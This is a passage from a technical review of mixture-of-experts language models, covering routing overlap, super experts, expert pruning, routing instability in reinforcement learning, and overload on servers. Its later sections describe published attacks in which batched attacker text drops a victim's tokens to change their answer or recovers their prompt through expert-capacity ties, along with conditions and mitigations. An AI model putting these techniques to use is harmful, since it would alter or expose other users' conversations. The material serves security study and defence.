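Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the same few experts receive most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They sorted the subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and recorded routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they found the K experts with the highest average routing weight for each domain, then compared these sets between domains. The overlap, calculated as in Manzoni's comparison of datasets, averaged 0.87 in all three models. When K is 8, this means two domains share, on average, between seven and eight of their top eight experts.

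From these experts they selected what they call a standing committee. Each member had to be in the top K in at least eight of the nine domains, and a candidate was excluded if another had both a better average rank and less variation in rank. This left between one and five experts in each layer. In the nineteenth layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts accounted for 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" were routed to committee experts in several domains, while technical terms were spread across many other experts. The model's two shared experts evidently did not handle all the processing common to different domains.

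Manzoni found an overlap of only 0.13 between OLMoE's busiest experts on Python exercises and on Wikipedia, which seems to contradict this finding, but the two studies measured different things. Manzoni counted every token in texts of different kinds, whereas Wang and colleagues by default read the routing at the last token of each multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words, and if these did, their last tokens would have a lot in common whatever the subject. Zhou and colleagues found that format alone has a large effect. Important neurons for multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same subject overlapped by 35 per cent, compared with more than 60 per cent between samples in the same format.

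The paper's summary also overstates the layer-by-layer figures. It says the committee consistently captures most of the routing weight, but the committee holds more than half in only 15 of the 90 layers across the three models, and in none of OLMoE's 16. In seven of OLMoE's layers, the "committee" is a single expert with 14 to 22 per cent of the weight, compared with 12.5 per cent for an expert that ran on every token with an even share of the weight.

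Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, combined into four groups. Small committees appeared again, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers they report, only eight of the 28 places on the web-text committees went to experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts do seem to be busy on any kind of text, but most committee members were stable only within one kind.

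A model can have both a committee of experts that serves all languages and other experts used mainly for one language. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six routed experts per token, so a committee of two leaves room for four others. Other researchers have used routing patterns to find language-specific experts and improve a model's performance in languages with little training data. Bar Joseph and colleagues saw a sharp drop in usage entropy for Hebrew in the last layers. Usage entropy depends on how a language uses the whole set of experts, which the top few ranks do not show.

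To test whether the committee matters, Wang and colleagues blocked it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct exam answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent with the committee blocked in layer 2, to 9 per cent in layer 10, where the committee is a single expert, and to 3 per cent in layer 26. More than a third of the questions then got no answer. The researchers did not block other experts for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether committee members matter more than equally busy experts outside the committee.

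### Super experts

The clearest case of a few indispensable experts involves those that occasionally produce enormous outputs, and has little to do with how often they run. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for such experts in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, the three with the largest output values reached 744, 540 and 430, while the next reached 63.5. Su and colleagues call these three, which sit in consecutive early layers, super experts. Mixtral has one, whose largest value was 5,600, compared with 302 for the runner-up.

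These outputs enter the hidden state and stay there through nearly all later layers. They occur at a few positions, typically the first token of a text, which then receive a large share of the attention weight. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. It seems to absorb attention when nothing else in the text is relevant. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the extreme values disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed.

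The table shows scores on mathematics tests before and after the removal. The last column gives the score when the researchers removed randomly chosen experts instead.

| Model | Super experts | Test | Full model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | GSM8K | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | GSM8K | 37.8 | 9.8 | 37.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | GSM8K | 57.3 | 24.3 | 58.2 |
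| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | MATH-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |

Other abilities declined less. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77.8 to 56.0 per cent on MMLU and from 79.5 to 76.1 per cent on an easy set of science questions. The same experts stood out on general web text, mathematics and code, and in both base and chat versions of the models.

Later papers sometimes use "super experts" to mean experts that the router selects very often, as He and colleagues do in their work on fine-tuning. But Su and colleagues define super experts by the size of their outputs, and the two groups can be quite separate. None of the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B is on the committee that Wang and colleagues found in the corresponding layers. In principle, an expert that ran only on the first token of each 2,000-token text would have a usage of 0.05 per cent, and the model could still depend on it.

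### Pruning by frequency and by contribution

Removing experts permanently is called pruning. It saves memory, but the model still runs K experts per token, so computation hardly changes. The obvious method is to remove the experts that run least often on a sample of text, called the calibration data.

Pruning by frequency did badly even in the early experiments on Mixtral. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) compared it with random removal and a search for the experts whose removal changed each layer's output least. The search did best, lowering the average score on a set of general tests by about 2.9 points when it removed two of every eight experts and by 7.1 points when it removed four. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) likewise found that pruning by frequency performed poorly on most datasets and often made the model collapse when few experts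 remained.

Trying every combination is practical with eight experts but impossible with hundreds. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a score that the developer can calculate for each expert separately:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$$

$X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens on which expert j runs. The score is the average size of what the expert adds to the layer's output on those tokens, so it doesn't depend on how often the expert runs. The method, called REAP, removes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

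Suppose in 1,000 tokens expert A runs 100 times and contributes an output of size 0.2 each time, while expert B runs five times and contributes 2.0 each time. Pruning by frequency removes B. Pruning by total contribution also removes B, since A's total is 20 and B's is 10. REAP removes A. If nothing replaced the missing expert, removing A would cause a total squared error of 4 in the layer's output, and removing B would cause an error of 20.

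Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with pruning by how often each expert is used and pruning by the size of each expert's output, ignoring the gate weight. The table shows their results after removing half the experts in every layer, with no further training. The coding and mathematics figures are each an average of two benchmarks. Lasby and colleagues did not report mathematics results for the two largest models.

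| Model | Test | Full model | Frequency | Output size | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Coding | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| | Mathematics | 88.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Coding | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| | Mathematics | 88.2 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 85.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Coding | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
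| | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Coding | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 64.3 |

Low usage is a poor guide to importance in the two largest models. Both lost almost all their coding ability when pruned by frequency but almost none when REAP removed the same number of experts. The collapse closely resembles what happens when a model loses its super experts. Pruning by frequency could remove a super expert that runs on few tokens, while REAP should keep it because of its large output. However, the comparison does not test this explanation, and pruning by frequency did slightly better than REAP on mathematics in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

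Lasby and colleagues call the coding results for the two largest models near-lossless, but REAP lowered multiple-choice scores by nearly 14 points for Kimi K2 and nearly 22 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kimi K2's score for using software tools over several turns of a conversation also fell, from 35.5 to 16.4 per cent. Removing only a quarter of the experts did far less damage. Kimi K2 then scored 77.3 on multiple choice, less than a point below the full model.

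The choice of calibration data mattered as much as the choice of score. The coding results came from models calibrated partly or wholly on code. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead, coding accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to zero. A model may therefore be able to write programs without half of its experts but still need those experts for most other tasks.

### Merging experts and pruning inside them

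Lasby and colleagues explain why merging similar experts can do more harm than pruning, even though merging keeps some of what each expert has learned. Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on half of their tokens, and the reverse on the other half. The best fixed blend weights the two outputs equally, so on every token it differs from the right mixture by 0.4 times the difference between the outputs. In a pruned model, the router can still control each remaining expert separately.

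The analysis is only approximate, because it treats a merged expert as an average of outputs, whereas real methods average parameters. The experimental results mostly match it on tasks where the model has to write an answer. At 50 per cent compression, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 36.4 on coding with one merging method and 54.1 with REAP. On multiple choice, it scored 54.2 with the same merging method and 50.3 with REAP. Multiple choice seems to depend less on fine control over the experts than writing a program does.

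*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares REAP with a newer merging method, REAM, on multilingual tasks from commercial use. REAM builds each group around a high-scoring expert and keeps only that expert's row in the router, instead of adding up the whole group's gate weights. The objection to adding gate weights therefore does not directly apply to REAM. The paper still favours pruning over merging, as its title indicates.

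Since experts mix several kinds of knowledge, removing parts of them may work better than removing whole experts. Zhou and colleagues used their neuron scores to remove individual neurons, keeping the same share in each layer but letting the number vary between experts. In GLM-4.7-Flash, removing a quarter of the neurons in the routed experts lowered the average over 11 tests from 74.7 to 71.9, while removing a quarter of the experts with REAP lowered it to 69.0. The difference came mainly from knowledge questions, and the coding scores were within 1.2 points of each other. At 50 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP did better, scoring 60.8 against 52.7 for the better of their two neuron methods.

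Here too, the result depended on the calibration text. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B using calibration text from 11 domains, and the model scored 4.0 on a set of Python exercises. It scored 66.8 with the same number of neurons when they calibrated only on the five domains that involve writing answers.

### What rarely used experts contribute

He and colleagues tested whether the busiest experts are enough on their own. They ranked the experts in GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, mainly by how active they were, and removed the lowest-ranked. Even when they kept the top 75 per cent, performance fell by more than 10 per cent. They conclude that rarely used experts hold small, scattered pieces of knowledge that the model needs.

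Lasby and colleagues report much smaller losses from removing a quarter of the experts, and how the experts were ranked explains only some of the difference. Even removing the least frequently used quarter from Qwen3-30B-A3B barely affected coding and mathematics, but it lowered the multiple-choice score from 72.1 to 60.0. Whether a rarely used expert appears redundant therefore depends largely on which tasks are tested.

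He and colleagues built their fine-tuning method on this finding. It keeps two experts in each layer permanently selected, but their gate weights still vary by token. After fine-tuning with this method on worked solutions, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 70.2 on four difficult science and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.3 for DenseMixer, which estimates gradients for experts that did not run.

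These gains do not show that knowledge from rarely used experts survived. He et al. choose the permanent experts from those the router already selects consistently. Every token then trains these experts, so they would probably improve whether or not they took over knowledge from the others. Benchmarks in the target subject also cannot measure what the model has lost in other subjects.

Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Suppose an expert runs on one token in a thousand, and removing it raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 2, which makes the correct next token about seven times less likely. The average loss then rises by 0.002, and a perplexity of 8.00 becomes 8.02. Few users will notice if the expert's tokens are spread thinly over all texts, but if they all come from one uncommon language or one branch of medicine, the model may become useless in that area while its benchmark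 scores stay the same.

REAP reduces this risk but does not remove it. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on roughly 2.1 million tokens for models of up to about 110 billion parameters. An expert that runs on one token in 100,000 would run about 21 times, which gives only a rough estimate of its average contribution. If an expert never runs on the calibration text, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. A large output is also not necessarily useful, so REAP may keep an expert that adds little of value.

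Whether rarely used experts can be safely removed therefore depends on the text used to measure how often each expert is used. This limits a defender who prunes them in the hope of removing a backdoor. It also means that a developer who measures usage on ordinary requests may remove experts that the model needs to refuse harmful ones.

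## How small changes in input or computation alter routing

Pruning forces a router to use different experts by removing some of them. Noise in the hidden states, a reworded prompt or a difference in rounding can also easily change which experts run. The evidence suggests that most of these changes do little harm unless they add up over many tokens or send tokens to experts that the router ranked far down. In those cases, a mixture-of-experts model might be more fragile than a dense one.

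### When a changed choice matters

As in the four-expert example, a small change can make a layer's output jump when two scores are nearly tied and the two experts compute different things. Near ties are more common in layers with more experts. If Mixtral's eight scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between the second and third highest would be 0.38 standard deviations. In a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, the gap between the eighth and ninth would be 0.06. Real scores are not independent, but recent models probably have many more near ties than Mixtral, though each swap usually affects a smaller share of the gate weight.

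The risk of a routing change also grows with depth. If each of 48 routers had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing an expert on a given token, 38 per cent of tokens would have at least one change. One change can lead to others in later layers, but each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the change affects only part of what the next layer receives.

### Image models under attack

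*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) compares sparse and dense models by their Lipschitz constants. A model's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that a model that memorises its training data needs many parameters to keep this constant low. Extra experts add many parameters but little computation, so they might make a model more robust.

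A model with top-K routing has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump. Puigcerver and colleagues therefore analysed a smooth version in which every expert runs, weighted by its softmax value. Its sensitivity at an input x is at most

$$\sum_{i} p_i(x)\,L_i \;+\; \Bigl\lVert \sum_{i} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)\,\bigl(e_i - \bar e(x)\bigr) \Bigr\rVert$$

where $L_i$ is expert i's own Lipschitz constant and $\bar e(x)$ is the average of the router's rows, weighted by the probabilities. The second term comes from the router. It vanishes when one expert has all the probability. With two experts at one half each, it becomes

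$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert E_1(x)-E_2(x)\rVert\;\lVert e_1-e_2\rVert$$

The router therefore makes the model most sensitive where it favours two experts about equally and they disagree.

The first term can favour a mixture. Suppose the experts are linear, the routing is fixed, and two experts receive inputs from perpendicular subspaces. If their slopes are 3 and 4, a single linear model that fits both needs a slope of 5. With E experts of equal slope, the dense model is $\sqrt{E}$ times as sensitive as each expert. Other data can reverse the result. If the two experts receive opposite inputs with the same correct answers, the best single linear model gives the same output for every input, so it is stable but useless.

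The researchers then attacked image classifiers by changing each pixel by up to a fixed amount, in 40 steps chosen to increase the model's error. The sparse model, V-MoE, ran 2 of 32 experts in every other feed-forward layer. Before any attack, it misclassified 17.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures, against 19.3 per cent for a dense model of the same basic design. It remained more accurate over a wide range of attack strengths. V-MoE used 12.4 billion operations per picture and the dense model 8.9 billion, although the paper describes the two as equal in computation. A larger dense model, which used 17.9 billion, roughly matched V-MoE.

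V-MoE kept this lead even though the attacks changed its routing. In one early layer, a stronger attack raised the measured change in routing from about 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing one of a token's two experts counts as 0.67 on this scale, so about three quarters of tokens may have had an expert replaced. Yet the stronger attack was only slightly more effective. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts on either side of a selection boundary compute similar things.

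*Robust Experts* cites two later comparisons. One found that sparse and dense image models behaved alike when trained on attacked inputs. In the other, Chen and colleagues concluded that sparse models can be more robust than dense ones.

The image results apply only partly to language models. The bound on the router's sensitivity applies to any hidden state, but someone who can only enter text cannot make tiny numerical changes to a word, as an attacker can to a pixel. Replacing a token greatly changes the hidden state at its position, and attention spreads some of that change to later positions. Each token a language model generates also becomes part of its input, so one changed token can alter the rest of an answer.

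### The same text on two engines

Running the same language model on the same text with two different programs shows how it responds to very small disturbances. Reinforcement learning does this routinely. An inference engine, a program built for fast generation, runs the model to produce answers to problems. A separate training engine then recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in those answers and updates the weights to make the tokens of good answers more probable. The two engines add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives slightly different results.

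Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared routing in the training and inference engines for Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,048 mathematics problems and the model's answers. About 10 per cent of routers selected different experts in the two engines, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A typical token had differences in about six of the 48 layers. If these differences were independent across layers, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have had at least one, so they seem to cluster in certain tokens, perhaps because one changed choice leads to others.

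The two engines also assigned different probabilities to the tokens. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.0015 between the engines for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model, and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense one. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the sparse model. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone does not prove that routing is responsible. But when Ma and colleagues made the training engine use the experts that the inference engine had selected, almost nine tenths of the gap between the models disappeared. This suggests that routing makes the sparse model less robust in this respect.

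Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain how such differences can disrupt training. The model that wrote an answer is not quite the one that training updates, so the algorithm can correct for this by weighting each token $y_t$ by a ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

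Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability in the inference engine, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training engine calculates with the same weights, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability after any updates to the weights. The first factor reflects the difference between the engines, and the second reflects how far the weights have changed since the model wrote the answer. A change in which experts are selected can affect both factors.

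A reward usually applies to a whole answer, so the exact correction multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. This product varies too much to be practical. Common algorithms weight tokens separately, which works only while

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_{t}\delta_t$$

where $1+\delta_t$ is token t's ratio. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is 1.0201 and the approximation gives 1.02. If a change of experts doubles the probability of both tokens, the product is 4 but the approximation gives 3.

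To address this, Ma and colleagues record the experts that the inference engine selects for each token and replay these choices in the training engine. The training engine still calculates the gate weights from its own scores, so the router keeps learning. The table compares GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without replay.

| Model and task | Updates per batch | Best score, GRPO | Collapse at step | Best score with replay | Collapse at step |
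|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics | 8 | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 | None |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, mathematics | 1 | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 | None |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base, mathematics | 1 | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 | None |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | Not stated | 31.8 | 90 | 38.6 | None |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned, mathematics | Not stated | 23.6 | 100 | 26.4 | None |

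The collapses are stronger evidence than the mathematics scores, because each score is the best a single run reached on the test problems, and runs that collapsed early had fewer chances to reach a high one. In the run that collapsed at step 60, the two engines' probabilities came to differ by more than a factor of two on over 10 per cent of tokens. With replay, this share stayed below 0.01 per cent. Replay added 3.45 per cent to the time per token.

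GSPO, an algorithm that calculates the ratio for whole answers, also prevented collapse, and did so without replay. It scored 66.8 in the setting where GRPO with replay scored 68.1.

Zheng and colleagues point out that replay also introduces a bias, because the model trains with recorded experts while users will get the experts that the finished router selects. A variant replays the choices the training engine made before its updates. This leaves the first update unbiased but does not remove the difference between the engines.

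Zheng and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model over hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They found that training needed replay when it made several updates from each batch of answers. With one update per batch, a basic algorithm that corrected for the ratio was the most stable. Ma and colleagues found replay useful even with one update per batch. One of their two runs that used a capped version of this correction without replay collapsed.

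The mismatch also affects attackers who search for a harmful input on their own copy of a model. Even with identical weights, the operator's server may select a different expert in at least one layer for most tokens. Rounding can also vary with the number of requests the server handles at once, so the same prompt may take different routes at different times. An attack that needs an exact set of experts in every layer would probably be unreliable. One that only needs routers to favour certain experts could still work, since about 90 per cent of routers made the same selection in both engines.

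### Noise and Bayesian routers

In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li tested larger disturbances by adding random noise to the hidden states that enter each router in IBM's Granite-3.1 3B, which has 40 experts in each of 32 layers. Li compared the experts selected with and without noise using the measure Manzoni used for overlap between datasets. If a router selects eight experts, replacing one gives a similarity of 0.78 and replacing two gives 0.60. The selections changed most in the first two layers, the last four, and two groups of layers in between.

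The noise was fairly large, although Li describes it as minimal. In the layer-by-layer test, the standard deviation of the noise in each entry was 1 per cent of the hidden state's average length. Over 1,536 entries, that gives a noise vector about 39 per cent as long as the hidden state. Much of the noise points in directions that do not affect the router's scores, but it is doubtful that noise this large leaves the meaning of the text unchanged.

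Li then replaced the routers in the most unstable layers with Bayesian ones, which represent uncertainty about the scores. Most of these routers draw many sets of scores, apply a softmax to each, average the results, and select the top K experts. This should make the selection depend less on any one near tie.

In the results table, the detection column shows how well the model's uncertainty about its answer separated medical exam questions from the elementary science questions Li had fine-tuned it on. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

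| Router | Similarity under noise | Detection | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-K | 0.650 | 0.762 | None |
| Random selection at a fixed temperature | 0.722 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random dropout of router inputs | 0.822 | 0.793 | 2.32% |
| Ten separately trained routers | 0.824 | Not reported | 0.66% |
| Random selection at a learned temperature | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.67% |
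| Separate distribution for each score | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.77% |
| Distribution over router weights | 0.883 | Not reported | 2.32% |
| Joint distribution over all scores | 0.897 | 0.853 | 1.07% |

Models with Bayesian routers were about as accurate as those with the standard router, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Averaging over uncertain scores cannot explain all of the gain in stability. Random selection should make two selections differ more, yet it produced more similar selections than the standard router did. The learned temperature often became so low that selection was almost deterministic, but similarity still rose to 0.840. The Bayesian routers had extra training, which may account for part of their advantage.

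Defenders could try to use a router's uncertainty to flag suspicious inputs. On a test of telling medical questions from school science, the variance of the scores in the router with a joint distribution reached 0.844, slightly below the 0.853 from ordinary uncertainty about the answer. Telling a disguised attack from a normal request is much harder than this test.

Another of Li's experiments supports the idea that many routing changes are harmless. Li replaced top-K selection with random sampling in one layer at a time, making experts with higher scores more likely to be chosen. Accuracy fell substantially in the first two layers but barely changed in most later ones.

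Rewording a text can alter routing more than noise does, because it changes the tokens. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* found limited routing overlap between different models' solutions to the same problem. This is consistent with an effect of rewording but doesn't isolate it, since the solutions may also have used different methods.

### Inputs that rely on weaker experts

A model that tolerates the use of experts ranked just below the router's top choices can still fail badly with much lower-ranked ones. When Teng and colleagues forced a model to use middle-ranked experts, its average loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 24 to 1,400.

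Ordinary inputs rarely cause errors on that scale, but text unlike the training data could send tokens to experts that have learned little about such text. Teng and colleagues designed distributionally robust training to reduce the harm by improving the worst experts in each layer. For each token, the method credits every selected expert with the token's loss, multiplied by the expert's gate weight and the length of its output. It adds up these credits, divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and keeps a running average $\hat\ell_i$ for each expert. It then updates each expert's weight in the training loss, $\mu_i$:

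$$\mu \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}(\mu + \eta\,\hat\ell)$$

This rule may do little for rarely used experts, because the credit is divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, not just those the expert processed. If gate weights and output lengths are equal, an expert with 1 per cent of the tokens and a loss of 5 gets one-eighth as much credit as an expert with 20 per cent and a loss of 2. The rule also separates experts only weakly. With a step $\eta$ of 0.01, running averages of 1 and 2 lead to weights that differ by about 1 per cent.

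The method nevertheless raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3 to 67.7 per cent in a model of 10.3 billion parameters, and from 54.0 to 55.2 per cent in a smaller one. It only slightly reduced the damage from forced misrouting. Teng and colleagues also tested 60,000 examples from six benchmark families absent from training. The experts' losses became slightly more even, with the standard deviation falling from 0.241 to 0.236, but the average loss rose slightly, from 3.151 to 3.157.

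The results also don't show that rarely used experts are worse at the tokens they receive. In the ordinary model, the least used group of experts had an average loss of 3.07, compared with 3.18 for the most used, but the less used experts may have received easier tokens. Training on data with very little text from some subjects or languages would better test whether undertrained experts cause harm, but Teng and colleagues leave that to future work.

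## What happens when an expert or its processor is overloaded

A router selects experts for each token without regard to how many other tokens it has already sent them, so on a busy server one expert can receive far more work than the rest. If the server caps the number of tokens each expert accepts, some tokens miss an expert that the router selected for them, and one user's text can change the answer another user gets. The server can instead process every token while the less busy processors wait, but then one user's text can delay another user's answer.

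### Expert capacity and token dropping

Expert capacity is the largest number of tokens from one batch that an expert may process. Early systems such as Switch Transformer gave every expert the same fixed number of places, because leaving room for any possible load wastes memory and computation. For a batch of T tokens, the usual formula is

$$B = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{K\,\gamma\,T}{N}\right)$$

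The capacity factor γ sets how many tokens each expert can take. At γ = 1, an expert has room for exactly an even share of the selections. At γ = N/K, it has room for every token in the batch, so the cap has no effect. For Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8 experts per token, N/K is 4.

When an expert is full, the server sends further tokens to another expert or drops them. A dropped token stays in the text, but the full expert doesn't process it. Its hidden state continues to the next layer with whatever the rest of the layer added.

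Suppose two users send two tokens each to a layer with two experts, and the router selects one expert per token. With a capacity factor of 1, each expert has room for two tokens. All four tokens score highest for expert 1, and the server fills places in batch order. The first user's tokens take both places, so the server drops the second user's tokens. If the first user had sent text that suited expert 2, expert 1 would have processed the second user's tokens. The model's answer to the second user may therefore depend on what the first user sent.

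Coming first in the batch gives only partial protection when K is 2, because the common procedure assigns every token's first choice before any token's second choice. The second user's first choices can therefore fill an expert before the first user's tokens are assigned to it as their second choice.

### Changing another user's answer

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed, through a small experiment at Google DeepMind, that an attacker could exploit this. Mixtral has no cap by default, so the researchers set a cap of 38 tokens per expert. Their batch contained eight prompts of 12 tokens each, 96 in total, which makes the capacity factor about 1.6. One prompt asked the model to solve "1+1=", and the attacker controlled the other seven.

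At first, the model's most likely next token was "2", at 25.9 per cent, followed by "1", at about 20 per cent. The researchers ran an automatic search for text in the other seven prompts that would reverse this order. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places in one expert, and the server dropped the only token from the victim's prompt that had been going to that expert. This made "1" the most likely next token.

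The attack also succeeded with a capacity factor of 0.8, but it failed at 2 and above and on unmodified Mixtral. The attacker had to share a batch with the victim, see the model's output scores and make sure the victim's prompt came last. When the victim's prompt came first, the attack did not change the answer.

Hayes and colleagues call this a proof of concept in a toy setting. They expect that such a small cap would damage answers to longer prompts, so an operator would have little reason to use it. The original answer was also only slightly more probable than the wrong one. When they reused the attacker's text with two other sums, it changed the answer to one and lowered the probability of the correct answer to the other by 1.5 per cent.

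Putting the prompts in random order stopped the search from succeeding, as did raising the capacity factor or selecting experts by random sampling instead of always taking the top K. The researchers do not claim that any of these changes guarantees protection, since a better search might still succeed. Removing the cap does prevent this attack, because no expert can then be full.

### Reading another user's text

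The same researchers, with Nicholas Carlini, later used a full expert to reveal what another user had written (*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch.

Suppose two tokens compete for an expert's last place. The token with the higher score gets it regardless of their order in the batch, but if the scores are exactly equal, the order decides. An attacker who guesses the victim's text correctly produces a token with the same hidden state as the victim's, and so the same score. Swapping the order of the two texts then changes which token the expert processes, and the attacker can see this change in the output for the guess. If the guess is wrong, swapping the order has no such effect.

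The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 secret tokens and 996 of 1,000 messages in full. It needed about 100 queries per token on average. The messages were common English words, spelled one letter at a time, so each token had only 27 possible values.

The conditions favoured the attacker even more than in the first experiment. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed them to use expert choice, and rounded values inside the model to five digits to produce exact ties. The attacker knew the weights, controlled each text's position in the batch, and could have the same secret processed repeatedly alongside new guesses.

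To interpret the output, the attacker also has to work out which experts processed the guess. In the general method, a model with D layers of N experts each has $2^{DN}$ possible routes to check on a local copy. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536 routes, but all 32 layers of Mixtral give $2^{256}$. Yona and colleagues say the attack is infeasible against real systems at present, though they suggest several ways to make it more efficient. Exact ties would probably be harder to produce on a real server, where rounding can vary with the number of requests in the batch.

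The main recommendation is to process different users' texts independently. Randomizing the batch order, the capacity or the routing would also disrupt the attack, because it relies on filling an expert to exactly the right point.

### Whether current servers let users affect each other's routing

Both attacks need a server on which one user's tokens affect which experts process another's. Most servers for open-weight models do not seem to work this way. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing models often run without dropping any tokens. According to Li's survey, in the most common design of 2026 the router selects the top K experts for each token separately, and the software processes every selected token. Programs such as MegaBlocks made this practical by letting the number of tokens per expert vary, instead of giving each expert a fixed number of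 places.

Neither source includes an audit of commercial services. Companies that serve closed models rarely publish how they route tokens, so some may still use a cap.

Caps could also return as a way to save time. He, Cai and colleagues found that the busiest expert in OLMoE received more than seven times the average load, out of a possible eight. They set the capacity factor to 1.5 and dropped the tokens with the lowest gate weights from each overfull expert. This made the mixture-of-experts layers 30 per cent faster but lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 64.0 to 63.1. When they instead dropped the tokens that came last in the batch, the score fell to 55.1.

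They prefer the first rule partly because its results do not depend on the order of the texts. But a token can still lose its place to higher-scoring tokens in the batch, so one user's text could displace another's. The method applies the cap separately on each processor, so this would affect only users whose texts share a processor.

Other proposals let tokens share experts across a batch. While a model writes, the processor spends much of its time loading expert weights. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit this loading. Each token goes to its few highest-ranked experts, and to lower-ranked ones only if the processor already has to load them for other tokens in the batch. With 16 requests at a time, this cut the time spent in the mixture-of-experts layers by 39 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 15 per cent in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

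How much one user's results depend on other users' text varies with the number of experts each token keeps for itself. When each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B kept only three, the model scored 37.4 on a coding benchmark. Adding experts that other tokens needed raised this to 61.2, close to the ordinary model's 62.1, so at that setting a user's results would depend heavily on the rest of the batch. When each token kept five, the score was already 63.2, and adding other tokens' experts brought no gain. Every token is guaranteed its own few experts whatever else is in the batch, which limits how much harm other users' text could do. An operator who chose the number for security would set it high enough to give good answers without any sharing.

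*XShare* (2026) also proposes choosing experts jointly for a whole batch. If servers adopt such methods, the kind of dependence that Hayes and colleagues had to add to Mixtral would become part of normal operation.

### All processors wait for the busiest

A server that drops no tokens can still have an overloaded processor. Under expert parallelism, each processor holds some of a layer's experts. It sends the hidden states of its own tokens to the processors that hold the selected experts, which send back their results. All the processors must wait for the busiest one to finish before the layer is complete.

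*GEM* (2026) gives an example with four experts on two processors. In one layer, the two busiest experts are both on the first processor, so the second is mostly idle. In the next layer, the reverse happens. The two processors do the same total work over both layers, but each layer takes longer than it would if its work were split evenly.

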